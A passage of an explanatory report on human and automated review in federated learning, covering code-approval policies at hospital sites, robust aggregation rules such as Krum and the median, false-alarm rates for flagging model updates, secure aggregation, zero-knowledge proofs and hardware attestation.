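When a job arrives, the server checks whether the researcher may submit jobs. Each site checks the researcher's permissions again just before the job runs, including whether the researcher may use custom code. The researcher may be offline by then. A site can therefore block a job that the server has accepted. Before version 2.2.1, the server enforced the policy for every site, so sites depended on another organisation to protect their machines.

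This policy doesn't require anyone to read the code. It can keep out strangers, but a trusted colleague could still submit a program with a serious mistake. A site that wants to review the code can add a check. In a 2023 post on NVIDIA's developer blog, Roche engineers explained how a data owner can approve a job and use hashes to block any later change. The hashes cover the job's configuration as well as its custom code, so changing a configuration setting requires a new approval.

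The effect of leaving a FLARE policy unset varies. If a site's authorisation policy has no rule for a command, FLARE refuses the command. But according to NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management*, a site without a privacy policy file applies no privacy controls of its own to the results it sends out. And in the source code of NVIDIA's *app authz* (2022), the function that checks for custom code approves every job if nobody has set up its validator. Open Health, by contrast, refuses a request when the permission is missing.

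### Running the code by hand

OpenFL's *InfoSec Overview* describes a framework that never sends executable code over the training connection. The code is already at the site, in the installed package and a project folder. Staff can review it before training begins, but nothing in this arrangement requires them to.

In vantage6, reviewers assess an algorithm before sites use it, and in PySyft the data owner approves or refuses a researcher's request to run code. Süwer and colleagues compared 14 frameworks and concluded that vantage6 fully met their requirement for traceable approvals and versions, while PySyft partly met it. They based these ratings on published descriptions, and they also presented their own framework as the only one that met every requirement.

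OHDSI, an international network for research on health records, relies most directly on a person. A study team distributes an analysis package, which runs at a site only if an analyst there starts it by hand. This suits an analysis that goes through the data once. The multiple sclerosis model took 50 rounds, and an analyst who had to start each one would spend a lot of time doing so, probably with less attention each time.

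The table compares the systems whose approval processes are described in the most detail. Some entries about code changes are inferences from each system's rules.

| System | Who reviews? | What do they review? | On by default? | What happens after a code change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-BioMed | Staff at the site | The plan's code, but not its arguments | No, as of May 2024 | The hash no longer matches, and the site must approve the new version |
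| Multiple sclerosis study | Central reviewers, then the site's data custodian | The model and the federated configuration | Yes, for all code in the study | The new version needs approval |
| FL-Net | The site's data owner; auditors can examine the tools | The tools, variables and patients in each request | Yes | The changed tool gets a new version, and the next run needs a new request |
| FLARE's authorisation policy | Nobody reads the code | The sender's role and organisation | Sites receive a default policy | A permitted sender can run the new code |
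| FLARE with the added hash check | The data owner | The configuration and custom code | No, the site must install it | The software blocks the job until the owner approves it |

### Approving a class of jobs in advance

A site can avoid reviewing every job by writing a policy on which kinds of job it will accept and letting software apply it. Kassem and colleagues propose a common machine-readable format for such policies. In their example, a hospital accepts a few training algorithms that it has assessed as sufficiently private, and requires at least one other data provider to take part. A researcher picks one of these algorithms and uploads a research proposal. A trusted third party reads the proposal, and software checks the algorithm, its settings and the number of participants. If everything is in order, the researcher receives a digital permission that can be used for several training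 requests.

In this design, people still judge the purpose of the research, which is hard to reduce to a rule. They no longer look at each program, but a program from an approved list needs less attention than a newly written one. The design could also allow custom code that passes a security review by an auditor or an automated analysis. Kassem and colleagues illustrate the design with worked examples but do not test how well hospitals write these policies.

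FLARE already has a rule of this kind for jobs without custom code. According to NVIDIA's *Unsafe Component Detection*, each site keeps a list of the software components that such jobs may load. For example, FLARE rejects a job whose configuration names a Python component that starts other programs, because that component is not on the list. FLARE skips this check when the site permits custom code for a job. This is reasonable because custom code can do the same things anyway, but it means that the riskiest jobs depend most on human review. NVIDIA warns that the list does not replace such a review.

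The default list also leaves out model classes and optimisers (the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters), so each site has to add the ones it needs. An administrator might find it quicker to add a whole machine-learning library than one component at a time. Jobs would stop failing, but the site would have approved a large amount of software that nobody there had examined.

According to NVIDIA's documentation in June 2026, a site with no list would reject these jobs. A July version of NVIDIA's `nvflare.app_common.default_component_policy` module describes a built-in list that applies instead, with an entry in the audit log. The newer behaviour is more convenient, but it leaves the decision to NVIDIA when a site has not written its own rule.

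An advance policy can be too broad even when it looks reasonable. The hospital in Kassem and colleagues' example permits federated averaging, in which sites train for a while before sending an update, and forbids federated stochastic gradient descent, in which they send an update after a single step. But federated averaging with one step over all of a site's data is the same calculation, so a policy that named only the algorithm would permit what the hospital meant to forbid. The policy would also need to set a minimum number of training steps. Apheris policies can limit parameters as well as name permitted computations, but whoever writes the policy has to anticipate the need for the limit.

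### Effort and risk

Suppose a federation has ten hospitals and a researcher submits 12 versions of the training code. If every hospital reviews every version, they carry out 120 reviews. If a single reviewer acts for all of them, only 12 reviews are needed. If each hospital instead sets a policy in advance, the hospitals make ten decisions, and software approves every version that follows the rules. Each decision is harder than an ordinary review, because the hospital has to anticipate code that nobody has written yet.

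Suppose ten hospitals are asked to run code with a well-hidden flaw that a reviewer misses 20% of the time. If they share one reviewer, there is a 20% chance that all ten run the flawed code. If each has its own reviewer, each hospital still has a 20% chance of missing the flaw, but the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, assuming their errors are independent. Any hospital that finds the flaw can warn the others. The real chance that all ten miss it is higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things, but separate reviews still offer some protection that a shared review does not. If hospitals instead rely on a policy that approves jobs in advance, and that policy is too broad, nobody reviews the code and similar jobs keep being approved until someone corrects the policy.

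Advance policies are therefore easier to justify when jobs resemble each other. A federation that repeatedly trains standard models with standard components gains a lot from these policies and gives up little. If researchers keep sending new code, a policy broad enough to admit all of it would restrict almost nothing and be hard to justify without local review.

Waiting for reviews can also delay a project. If each of ten hospitals has a 90% chance of answering within a week, and they answer independently, the chance that all ten answer by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. FL-Net lets training start once three sites have agreed, though the federation can change that number. Hospitals that approve later miss that run, which gives them a reason to review the code promptly.

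These figures are illustrative, and the error rate is invented. Cremonesi and colleagues warn of delays but don't give review times. Hindawi and colleagues describe manual code review as a burden, which is credible because they run such a system, but they don't measure it. Süwer and colleagues tested FL-Net with simulated sites on a shared server, so their results don't show how carefully hospital staff would read a request. A federation could measure its own review times and error rate by timing each approval and occasionally submitting a harmless plan with a known flaw to see how many sites approve it.

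## Can a person tell whether a model update should be accepted?

An approved hospital running approved code can still send back a bad update, because its records may contain errors or someone there may have tampered with the result. The best time to catch a bad update is before aggregation, while it is still separate from the others. In one recent project, people moved each update by hand, which gave them a chance to catch bad ones in every round.

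In *FedMann*, Sommers, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The US Veterans Affairs health system (VA) had 4,887 patients and Boston Medical Center had 261. The model predicts which patients will not receive the recommended first treatment, so that staff could one day offer them help early. The training rounds followed the usual cycle, except that people uploaded the parameters and patient counts to a private online repository and ran the averaging script themselves.

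Two people completed three rounds in about 30 minutes, typing five commands per round. Before each upload, someone checked that it contained no patient records. Scripts also checked that the parameter names from the two sites matched exactly, so that the software would not average a value for age with one for smoking. Neither check was meant to test whether the values made sense.

A reviewer could also have tried to judge whether the parameter values made sense, because the model was a logistic regression with only 29 parameters, each with a meaning. For example, a value of 0.7 for living far from the hospital would roughly double the odds of the predicted outcome, and a cancer doctor could say whether that was plausible. But only two of Boston's patients lived 125 km or more away, compared with 1,100 of the VA's, so a strange value from Boston for that parameter might reflect one or two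 unusual patients.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. On Boston's test patients, the federated model scored 0.68 and Boston's own model scored 0.70. On the VA's test patients, the federated model and the VA's own model both scored 0.70, while Boston's model scored 0.64.

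Boston supplied 156 of the 3,088 training patients, so its updates had a weight of about 5%, even though it had treated 107 of the 283 women in the study. When the researchers gave both sites equal weight, the AUC on Boston's patients rose from 0.68 to 0.70, a difference that could easily be chance. Since a tenfold increase in Boston's weight barely changed the AUC, a person watching test results might also miss a moderately bad update from Boston.

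Some mistakes, such as a wrong patient count, would be easier to catch. Each site reports its own count, and if Boston had reported 15,600 patients instead of 156, its weight would have jumped from 5% to 84%. Anyone who remembered the size of Boston's dataset would have noticed.

The study shows that people can run a small federation by hand, but it doesn't show whether they can detect a bad update, because nobody planted one. Sommers and colleagues expect checking parameters by hand to remain practical for models with few parameters, but not for very deep neural networks.

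### What a reviewer sees when the model is large

Reading seven billion parameters, the size of the chemistry model in the national laboratories' run, would take about 222 years at one per second. It would also be pointless, because a single parameter in a neural network rarely means anything by itself. Reviewers instead rely on summaries of each update, provided that secure aggregation does not hide it:

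- **Size.** The usual measure is the norm, ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + …). An update that changes two parameters by 3 and 4 has a norm of 5.
- **Similarity to other updates.** Cosine similarity, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.
- **Validation loss.** This is the model's error on a set of test records once the update has been applied.
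- **History.** A reviewer can compare a participant's latest update with its earlier ones.

An update's size, its direction and its effect on validation loss can all mislead a reviewer. An update may be large because a hospital trained for longer, or point in an unusual direction because the hospital's patients are unusual. Validation loss depends on whose records the coordinator uses for testing. If 980 of 1,000 test patients come from general hospitals, an update that helps the other 20 but causes a few more errors among the 980 will look harmful.

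History is probably the most useful of the four for hospitals, because it compares a hospital with itself. If a hospital's updates differ from everyone else's every month, the difference may reflect its patients, while a sudden change suggests that something has happened there. But a history takes time to build up. *VADAF* (Meng, Wei and colleagues, 2021), which presents a visual tool for inspecting participants, reports that participants' results first spread out and then converged during training, so abnormal participants became obvious only later. FedMann stopped after three rounds, which would have given a reviewer very little to compare.

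### Rules that limit outliers

Robust aggregation handles outliers without waiting for anyone to review these summaries. Suppose five hospitals of equal size send updates that change one parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0. The plain mean is 13.2 / 5 = 2.64, more than twice what any of the first four hospitals sent.

**Norm clipping** shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a limit C and leaves its direction alone:

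u′ = u · min(1, C / ‖u‖)

With C = 2, the 9.0 becomes 2.0 and the mean falls to 6.2 / 5 = 1.24.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Here it is 1.1.

The **trimmed mean** drops the b highest and b lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. With b = 1, it drops 0.9 and 9.0, and the result is (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 3 = 1.1.

**Krum** selects one whole update, the one closest to its neighbours. If there are n updates and the federation expects at most f bad ones, each update i gets the score

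s(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to i

and the lowest score wins. With n = 5 and f = 1, the sum covers the two nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and so does 1.1. The values 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and 9.0 scores 7.8² + 7.9² = 123.25. Krum therefore uses 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how the software breaks ties.

| Rule | Result when the fifth value is 9.0 | Result when the fifth value is 90 |
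|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.64 | 18.84 |
| Norm clipping, C = 2 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |

Under the four robust rules, the fifth hospital gains nothing by sending a more extreme value. People still have to choose C, b and f in advance, and they rarely know how many bad participants to expect. Bad updates can get through if f is too low, and the rule discards good information in every round if b is too high. Krum is also wasteful in a small federation, because it uses one hospital's update and ignores the other four.

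These rules assume that harmful updates are outliers that distance or size can distinguish from honest ones, an assumption *Fairis* (2026) states explicitly. An attacker who knows this can make a harmful update look ordinary, so an update in the normal range may still be harmful, whether software or a person checks it.

### When the outlier is an honest hospital

Suppose the parameter controls how strongly a sepsis model reacts to a low white blood cell count. Four of the hospitals are general hospitals. The fifth is a cancer centre, where chemotherapy leaves many patients with few white cells and little defence against infection, so 9.0 could be the right value for its patients.

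The other four values are the same whether the cancer centre is honest or malicious. Neither a formula nor a person can distinguish the two cases from these five numbers alone. The median is 1.1 with the cancer centre and would have been 1.05 without it, so the centre raises the parameter by 0.05.

Accepting the update as submitted may also be wrong. The plain mean of 2.64 may be too high for the general hospitals and too low for the cancer centre. The underlying problem may be that these hospitals need different models, and somebody has to recognise that.

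*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, the trimmed mean and Krum rely heavily on honest participants having similar data. *ProDiGy* (2025) adds that the more participants' data differ, the harder it is to tell bad updates from honest ones. According to *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), the classical rules may exclude minority participants whose updates carry useful information.

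*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. It studied federations that deliberately give more influence to participants whose records the model handles badly. These participants send larger updates for a legitimate reason, so a check on size is likely to reject them. In each attacked round, ten honest participants and four attackers sent updates. Screening by size rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of the honest updates from participants the model served worst, and 91.7% in the worst case. It caught only 61.1% to 68.6% of the bad updates.

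FUSE, the paper's own method, did much better. The coordinator uses 20 labelled examples of each category to work out what an honest update could look like. FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from the worst-served participants. Finding 20 examples per category is easy for images and news articles, but a hospital federation would have to obtain patient records for the coordinator, which it was trying to avoid. Those records would also have to include patients like those at the cancer centre.

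Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) calls this the "robustness tax". Krum, for example, discards a fixed number of updates whether or not any are malicious. Without attackers, Sun and colleagues' news model classified 81.5% of articles correctly under the ordinary fairness-weighted average and 72.7% under Krum. But on handwritten characters, Krum raised accuracy from 63.8% to 78.5%. A federation would need to measure the change in accuracy on its own task before deciding whether the protection justifies it.

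Robust aggregation tends to reduce performance most where participants' data differ most. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which Krum and the median performed worse when participants had very unequal data than when they had similar data. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point, can give biased results when there are outliers. It fails when the data are very unequal and there are many outliers.

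*FUSE* got its figures from public datasets divided among simulated participants. They show that false exclusion can be common, but not how many honest hospitals a real federation would exclude. A real federation would struggle to measure this, because nobody in it has a list of which updates were honest.

### Why most alarms would be false

One compromise is to let software flag suspicious updates and have a person decide whether to accept them. Whether this is workable depends on how many updates the software flags. In a hypothetical round with 1,000 updates, 1% are bad. The software catches 95% of the bad updates and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

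- Bad updates flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Honest updates flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- Total flagged: 59
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.5 / 59, or about 16%

Reviewing the 59 flags in a round takes about two hours at two minutes each. Roughly five out of six flagged updates are honest, so a reviewer who rejected every flagged update would discard about 50 honest ones per round to stop nine or ten bad ones. The detector would still miss one bad update every two rounds.

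Even if the detector caught every bad update, the share of correct flags would rise only to about 17%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help far more. The detector would then raise about 19 flags, half of them correct, and reviewing them would take about 39 minutes. The share of correct flags also depends on how common bad updates are. If only one update in 1,000 were bad, the original detector would raise about 51 flags, about 2% of them correct.

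In a cross-device federation that runs a round every 86 seconds, two hours of review per round would keep about 82 people busy around the clock. Two minutes is very little time to judge an update from an anonymous phone, and the reviewer has nobody to contact about it. Some reviewers would probably just accept the detector's score.

With ten hospitals and the same false-alarm rate, there would be one false alarm every two rounds on average, and staff could spend a morning on each. But some honest hospitals are more likely than others to set off the detector, and the cancer centre might do so every round. Its staff would have to explain themselves each time, and after the tenth explanation a reviewer might approve the centre's updates without looking. That would save the centre's staff work, but it would also help anyone who later took control of the centre's computer to get harmful updates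 approved.

### What happened when people inspected participants

Several research groups have built visual tools for finding abnormal participants. A typical tool plots each participant as a point, places similar participants close together and lets the user open a participant's history. A few studies have asked very small groups of people to try such tools.

*FACDVis* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test, which had six users. All six identified the same abnormal participants and the rounds in which those participants had behaved abnormally. They had more trouble identifying the types of attack. Two users named all four types, one named two, and three recognised only free-riding, in which a participant benefits from the shared model without doing its share of the training.

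This is encouraging for detection, but a federation usually needs the explanation too, because it would treat a hospital with mislabelled records very differently from one planting a hidden flaw. The results table lists what users identified correctly, but not how many honest participants they wrongly accused.

In a separate run with 100 participants, 80 of them abnormal, the method recognised 94% of the abnormal ones on average. Most automatic rules would fail in that situation because they rely on an honest majority. However, a group of hospitals that checked each other before joining is unlikely to have so many abnormal participants.

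Meng and colleagues interviewed three experts (a professor and two doctoral students) while they used VADAF to inspect a model that learned to recognize handwritten digits. The experts found VADAF useful for locating suspicious participants, but two said its picture of parameter differences would convey little for a model with many parameters.

In the researchers' own exploration with VADAF, the tool flagged several participants as outliers, although they performed noticeably better than malicious ones. The researchers opened the original training data to find out why, and saw that the digits were slanted or incomplete. A real coordinator could not have opened that data, and so would not have known why these participants looked odd. Zhou, Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in *Visual Analysis of Heterogeneous Text Data based on Federated Learning*, because their simulation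 displays participants' data that a real server could not access.

The success of VADAF's automatic detector also depended on the size of the disturbance. It found every participant that added substantial random noise or reversed the signs of its update. It did not detect very small amounts of noise, but these had no obvious effect on accuracy. It also missed participants that had mislabelled a small number of images, which seems more worrying because hospitals can easily do this by accident.

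Other evaluations provide less evidence. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Inspecting the Running Process of Horizontal Federated Learning via Visual Analytics*, evaluated their tool with two case studies and expert feedback. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *FedCare*, addressed a harder problem with a tool that assesses whether a failure is malicious or innocent and recommends a defence to a human analyst. They tested it with two case studies, an experiment and an expert interview. The journal publisher's summary, *FedCare* (Frontiers Journals, 2026), describes this kind of supervision as more reliable than full automation, but the improvement it reports comes from comparing federations with and without FedCare's diagnosis. Showing that the analyst adds something would require a comparison between FedCare used by an analyst and FedCare applying its own recommendations.

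Software can do part of this work without a person. *FedDebug* (2023) lets an engineer pause a run and step backwards and forwards through rounds and participants. It also finds faulty participants automatically by comparing how the neurons in their models respond, without needing test data. It found the faulty participant every time when there was only one, and was 90.3% accurate when there were several. These figures measure only the automatic detection, not what an engineer's inspection would add. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) plots how each participant's errors and decisions change over the rounds, then uses the same information to weight participants automatically.

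### Looking from the hospital's side

A person at the hospital can see the records behind an update, which gives them a large advantage over the coordinator's staff. *HetVis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for people at such a site. The site trains a second model on only its own data and compares that model's predictions with the shared model's. The tool then groups the records on which the two models disagree, and an analyst looks through the groups.

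In one demonstration, two sites trained a model to recognise whether people in photographs were wearing face masks. After 90 rounds, the models disagreed on 547 of one site's records. One group of these records contained seven pictures of a person holding a banana over their mouth, which the site had labelled as a mask. Other groups showed real masks with unusual patterns, which the shared model had missed. By round 200 the shared model had learned to recognise most of the patterned masks, so that difference between the sites had been useful, but the model had also begun to classify a banana as a mask.

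The coordinator might have noticed that this site's updates were different, but could not have told the helpful patterned masks from the bananas. The analyst could tell them apart by looking at the pictures. The right response was also more precise than rejecting the update, because the site could correct the labels and tell the other participant.

Wang and colleagues showed the tool to three federated learning researchers for about an hour each. All three said it would help them form better hypotheses about how the sites' data differed. The study did not measure how many labelling errors they found, and the researchers themselves had chosen the examples. The approach also depends on an honest site, since a malicious one would have no reason to report problems in its own data.

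### Exclude, quarantine or audit later

A federation has to decide in advance what happens to a flagged update. It can let software exclude the update, hold it until someone has investigated, or accept it and investigate afterwards.

| Response | What happens to the round? | What happens to an honest but unusual hospital? | Where is it practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exclusion | It continues without the update | It loses its influence, perhaps in every round | Phones, and obvious faults anywhere |
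| Quarantine with review | It waits, or continues without the update for now | It gets a chance to explain | Small federations with slow rounds |
| Audit after the fact | It continues with the update | It keeps its influence unless the audit goes against it | Low-risk models and patterns too subtle to flag in one round |

Automatic exclusion is the only realistic choice for phones, and losing one honest phone hardly matters when thousands of others have similar data. As with eligibility rules, someone should still check the totals for groups of users whom the rule keeps excluding. In a hospital federation, automatic exclusion is also reasonable for plainly broken updates, such as those with missing values or the wrong number of parameters.

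Quarantine suits disputed cases among hospitals. In *FedDLAD*, Ding, Yang and Huang criticise detectors that divide participants into only trusted and untrusted groups. Quarantine provides a category between the two. In the cancer centre's case, the reviewer could first check the number of patients, the code version and the centre's previous updates, then call the centre to ask whether it had changed its equipment, its coding of diagnoses or the patients it included.

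The coordinator could then build the model with and without the disputed update, and each hospital could test both versions on its own patients. If the update helps the cancer centre and does no harm elsewhere, the federation should accept it. If it harms every hospital, including the cancer centre, it is probably faulty. If it helps the cancer centre and harms the others, the federation may need to let the centre adapt its own version of the model. However, a hospital could lie about its results, and a hospital that received both versions might be able to work out the cancer centre's update from the difference between them.

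The federation must also decide what happens while an update awaits review. If training waits for one day in each of 50 rounds, the project takes 50 days longer. If training continues, the update goes out of date, because the cancer centre calculated it from a model that the other participants have since updated. If nobody completes the review and the default is to exclude the update, quarantine amounts to automatic exclusion with a right of appeal.

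Auditing updates after they are accepted avoids the delay of reviewing them first, and an auditor can use evidence from many rounds, which helps with small deviations that all point the same way. But the update is already in the model, so the federation may have to return to an earlier version and train again. An audit also requires suitable records. The minimum log that GovTech recommends for a pilot includes who took part, which settings they used, who dropped out and where the saved models are. From this log, an auditor could see which hospitals were present in the round when the model got worse, but not which of them was responsible.

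Keeping every update would solve that problem, but someone who obtained the archive could try to infer information about patients. Meng and colleagues suggest storing only an image of how each update differs from the shared model. That would be safer, though an auditor could check only the differences someone had chosen to show in the image.

Someone must be able to act on what the federation records. *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2026) presents a dashboard on which operators can compare participants, inspect anomalies and trace the signed evidence behind them. The scores do not currently change who takes part or how much weight an update gets automatically. An operator who sees a problem would have to intervene by some other means, and the federation must agree beforehand who may do so.

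## What can be reviewed when individual updates are hidden?

Many federations use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the coordinator, because an update can reveal the training records used to compute it. However, a reviewer or a program has to see an update to judge it.

Suppose a model predicts the length of a hospital stay by multiplying each of a patient's values by a parameter, then adding up the results and a constant. A hospital trains it for one step on one patient. The change in the age parameter equals the patient's age times the change in the constant. If the constant changes by 0.02 and the age parameter by 1.3, the patient is 1.3 / 0.02 = 65 years old. More patients and more steps make recovering a patient's age much harder but do not rule it out.

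The coordinator's staff should not see any individual hospital's update, but they cannot identify a bad update without seeing it. This conflict is hard to avoid because a reviewer needs to see the same numbers that should be hidden from a curious employee, and the two may be the same person.

### How the masks cancel

In the usual version of secure aggregation, each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose sites 1, 2 and 3 have updates of 5, 7 and −40. Sites 1 and 2 share a mask of 10, sites 1 and 3 share a mask of 3, and sites 2 and 3 share a mask of −6.

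| Site | Update | Masking | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 10 + 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | − 10 + (−6) | −9 |
| 3 | −40 | − 3 − (−6) | −37 |
| Sum | −28 | 0 | −28 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server obtains only the sum, −28.

With masks this small, −37 still looks suspicious. Real protocols draw masks from a very large range and let numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers wrap at 1,000 and the masks are 412, 873 and 250, the server receives 290, 845 and 837, any of which could hide any update. They add up to 1,972, which wraps to 972. That is 28 short of 1,000, so the server still recovers −28.

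The total hides the outlier, since updates of −9, −9 and −10 would give the same sum. If earlier totals were near 18, a reviewer might notice a problem but could not tell which site caused it. The median of the three updates is 5, but the server cannot calculate a median from a sum. The reviewer could discard the whole round, but that would also discard the two good updates, and site 3 could send a similar update in the next round.

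The masks protect sites from the server better than from each other. Every site receives the new model and can work out the sum from it. If only sites 1 and 2 had taken part, the sum would be 12, and site 1 could subtract its own 5 to find that site 2's update was 7. With three sites, any two can work out the third's update by sharing their own. Differential privacy helps if each site adds noise before sending its update, as in GovTech's reference software, because the others can then recover only a noisy version.

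If site 3 disconnected, the server would add 18 and −9 and get 9 instead of 12, because two masks would no longer cancel. Sites usually prepare for dropouts by giving each other shares of the secrets behind their masks, so that enough sites together can reconstruct the leftover masks for the server to remove.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) discusses two ways a server can get around the masks. It can compare sums from different rounds. If it gets −28 with site 3 and 12 without it, and the other updates have hardly changed, site 3 sent about −40. A dishonest server can also send different models to different participants. To prevent this, participants can send a hash of the model they received to a small committee, which leaves out anyone whose hash differs from the majority's. People can review such safeguards without seeing an update. They can also set a minimum number of participants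 per sum and check the log, where GovTech wants each pilot to record whether secure aggregation was on.

### Proofs that an update is within a limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden number meets a condition without revealing the number. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists conditions such as a limit on the update's norm and the correct execution of a training step. Designers keep the conditions simple because participants have to do the extra computation.

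Suppose the limit is 10 in either direction. Site 3 cannot produce a valid proof for −40, so the server leaves it out and gets a sum of 12. The failed proof also identifies site 3, so somebody can call and ask why it failed. But site 3 could send −10 with a valid proof. The sum would then be 2, and nobody could tell what site 3 had done.

Armadillo uses proofs of this kind in federations of many devices. Each participant proves to the server that its update's norm and largest single value are within set limits. On an Apple M4 chip, proving this took a participant about 1.1 seconds for roughly 1,000 parameters and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. The server needed another 3 to 15 milliseconds per participant. In simulations with 1,000 participants, a full aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust, the closest earlier system. Armadillo was faster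 mostly because it needs fewer message exchanges and so spends less time waiting.

These models are very small compared with the keyboard models of up to 10 million parameters that Google has trained in its new system. If proof time kept growing in proportion to model size, a single proof for a 10-million-parameter model would take about two and a half hours on the same chip. Ma and colleagues say that very large models are outside Armadillo's scope. They also prove privacy only against a server that follows the protocol, so somebody still has to check that the server does.

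People must also choose the limit on update size without seeing honest updates. Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates stopped nearly all attacks that relied on enlarged updates. But one honest update in ten exceeds that limit. If most of these come from a cancer centre with unusual patients, the centre would repeatedly have to shrink its updates to get them accepted.

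### Adding up in groups

The coordinator can also run secure aggregation separately in several groups. If nine sites form three groups of three and the sums are 18, 17 and −28, the third group stands out. This method needs no proofs, and it reduces the number of pairs that have to agree on a mask from 36 to 9. The server can drop the third group or apply a robust rule to the three sums, although dropping the group also discards the updates of two honest sites.

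If 5% of participants are bad and the coordinator randomly assigns all participants to groups of ten, about 40% of groups (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will contain at least one bad participant. Dropping these groups would discard 40% of the updates to remove the bad 5%. With groups of three, the share of groups dropped falls to 14%, but each update is then hidden among only two others.

Changing the groups from round to round would help identify a bad participant, but it would also help a curious server operator estimate what an honest one had sent. A person has to choose the group size and so decide how much privacy to give up for a better chance of locating a fault. A normal group sum is weak evidence that each member's update is normal, since one site's +40 can cancel another's −40.

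### Robust rules applied to hidden updates

In principle, a federation can compute robust rules on encrypted updates. *ByzSFL* (2025) notes that encryption complicates even a simple limit on the norm. The median and Krum are harder still because they involve sorting, as Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*. An ordinary sorting program takes different steps depending on the numbers, so anyone who watched the steps would learn something about them. To reveal nothing, a program must always do as much work as the worst case requires.

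*SLVR* (2025) divides this work among several computing parties. They calculate the norm of every hidden update, find the median norm and reject any update whose norm reaches a chosen multiple of it. With norms of 5, 7 and 40 and a multiple of 2, the limit is 14, so the parties reject site 3's update without anyone seeing it. People don't have to guess a fixed limit, but they still choose the multiple and have to trust the computing parties not to pool what they hold. More flexible checks can require a great deal of computation. EIFFeL, an earlier system, can test hidden updates against almost any rule, but according to Ma and colleagues, each participant's work grows with the square of the number of participants, so ten times as many participants would mean a hundred times as much work for each.

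Lesaignoux and colleagues address a different problem, a coordinator that cheats. Their coordinator sees every update, but outsiders can check what it does with them:

1. Each site publishes a commitment to its update, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents the site can no longer change.
2. The coordinator compares the direction of each update with the average direction, and excludes updates whose cosine similarity is below a threshold.
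3. It publishes a proof that it considered every submitted update, applied the threshold correctly and averaged the rest.

Across six attacks and three datasets, the rule's accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points below that of ordinary training without an attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1, so the rule did no worse than these two despite being restricted to operations that are easy to prove. An earlier method by the same researchers lost only 1.8 points but is impractical to prove. In a separate prototype, generating and checking the proofs took minutes and required hundreds of megabytes of storage, which seems acceptable for hospitals that spend months collecting scans.

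A published proof can be valid even when the decision it certifies is bad. For example, one variant uses the average similarity as its threshold, which the researchers acknowledge could exclude up to half the sites even when all of them are honest.

It also hides which sites the coordinator excluded, even from those sites, partly because attackers could use this information to stay just above the threshold. An excluded cancer centre could not appeal unless the coordinator's staff told it about the exclusion. To let hospitals explain unusual updates, a federation would have to give up some of this secrecy.

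### Checking the code instead of the update

Attestation helps keep fake phones out of a federation. It can also identify the program that trusted hardware is running, usually by its hash, so a reviewer can check whether each participant ran the agreed code even if nobody looks at the update.

*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every step of a training run. Whenever a site trains the model or adds noise, or the coordinator combines updates, the hardware signs a record with hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor links these records into a chain and checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If a site skips the noise step, the coordinator's input matches the output of training instead, and the auditor can see that the noise step is missing. The auditor can also detect changed code, updates altered in transit and a dataset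 that changes partway through training.

The system slowed training by less than 12% in tests with up to four participants. In one run, training a language model took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721. The researchers used artificial records to estimate that an audit of 100 participants over 1,000 rounds would take 19 seconds. Their full design needs changes to the chip maker's firmware, so they tested a version with slightly weaker security.

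ExclaveFL is not designed to detect data poisoned before training. If a hospital has mislabelled its scans, the records will still show that the approved program ran correctly, even though the labels were wrong. The system also does not hide updates by itself, though a federation could combine it with secure aggregation. People still have to read the code and decide which versions are acceptable.

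Google's keyboard system, which Daly and colleagues describe, now uses attestation in production. Under the old system, a phone's owner could, with considerable effort, inspect its software but could not check what the server did. Now a key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases decryption keys only to software named in a published policy. An outsider can read how the published program adds noise and how much privacy loss it allows. Some settings and data-processing steps remain private, so the outsider also has to work out whether they could weaken the guarantee.

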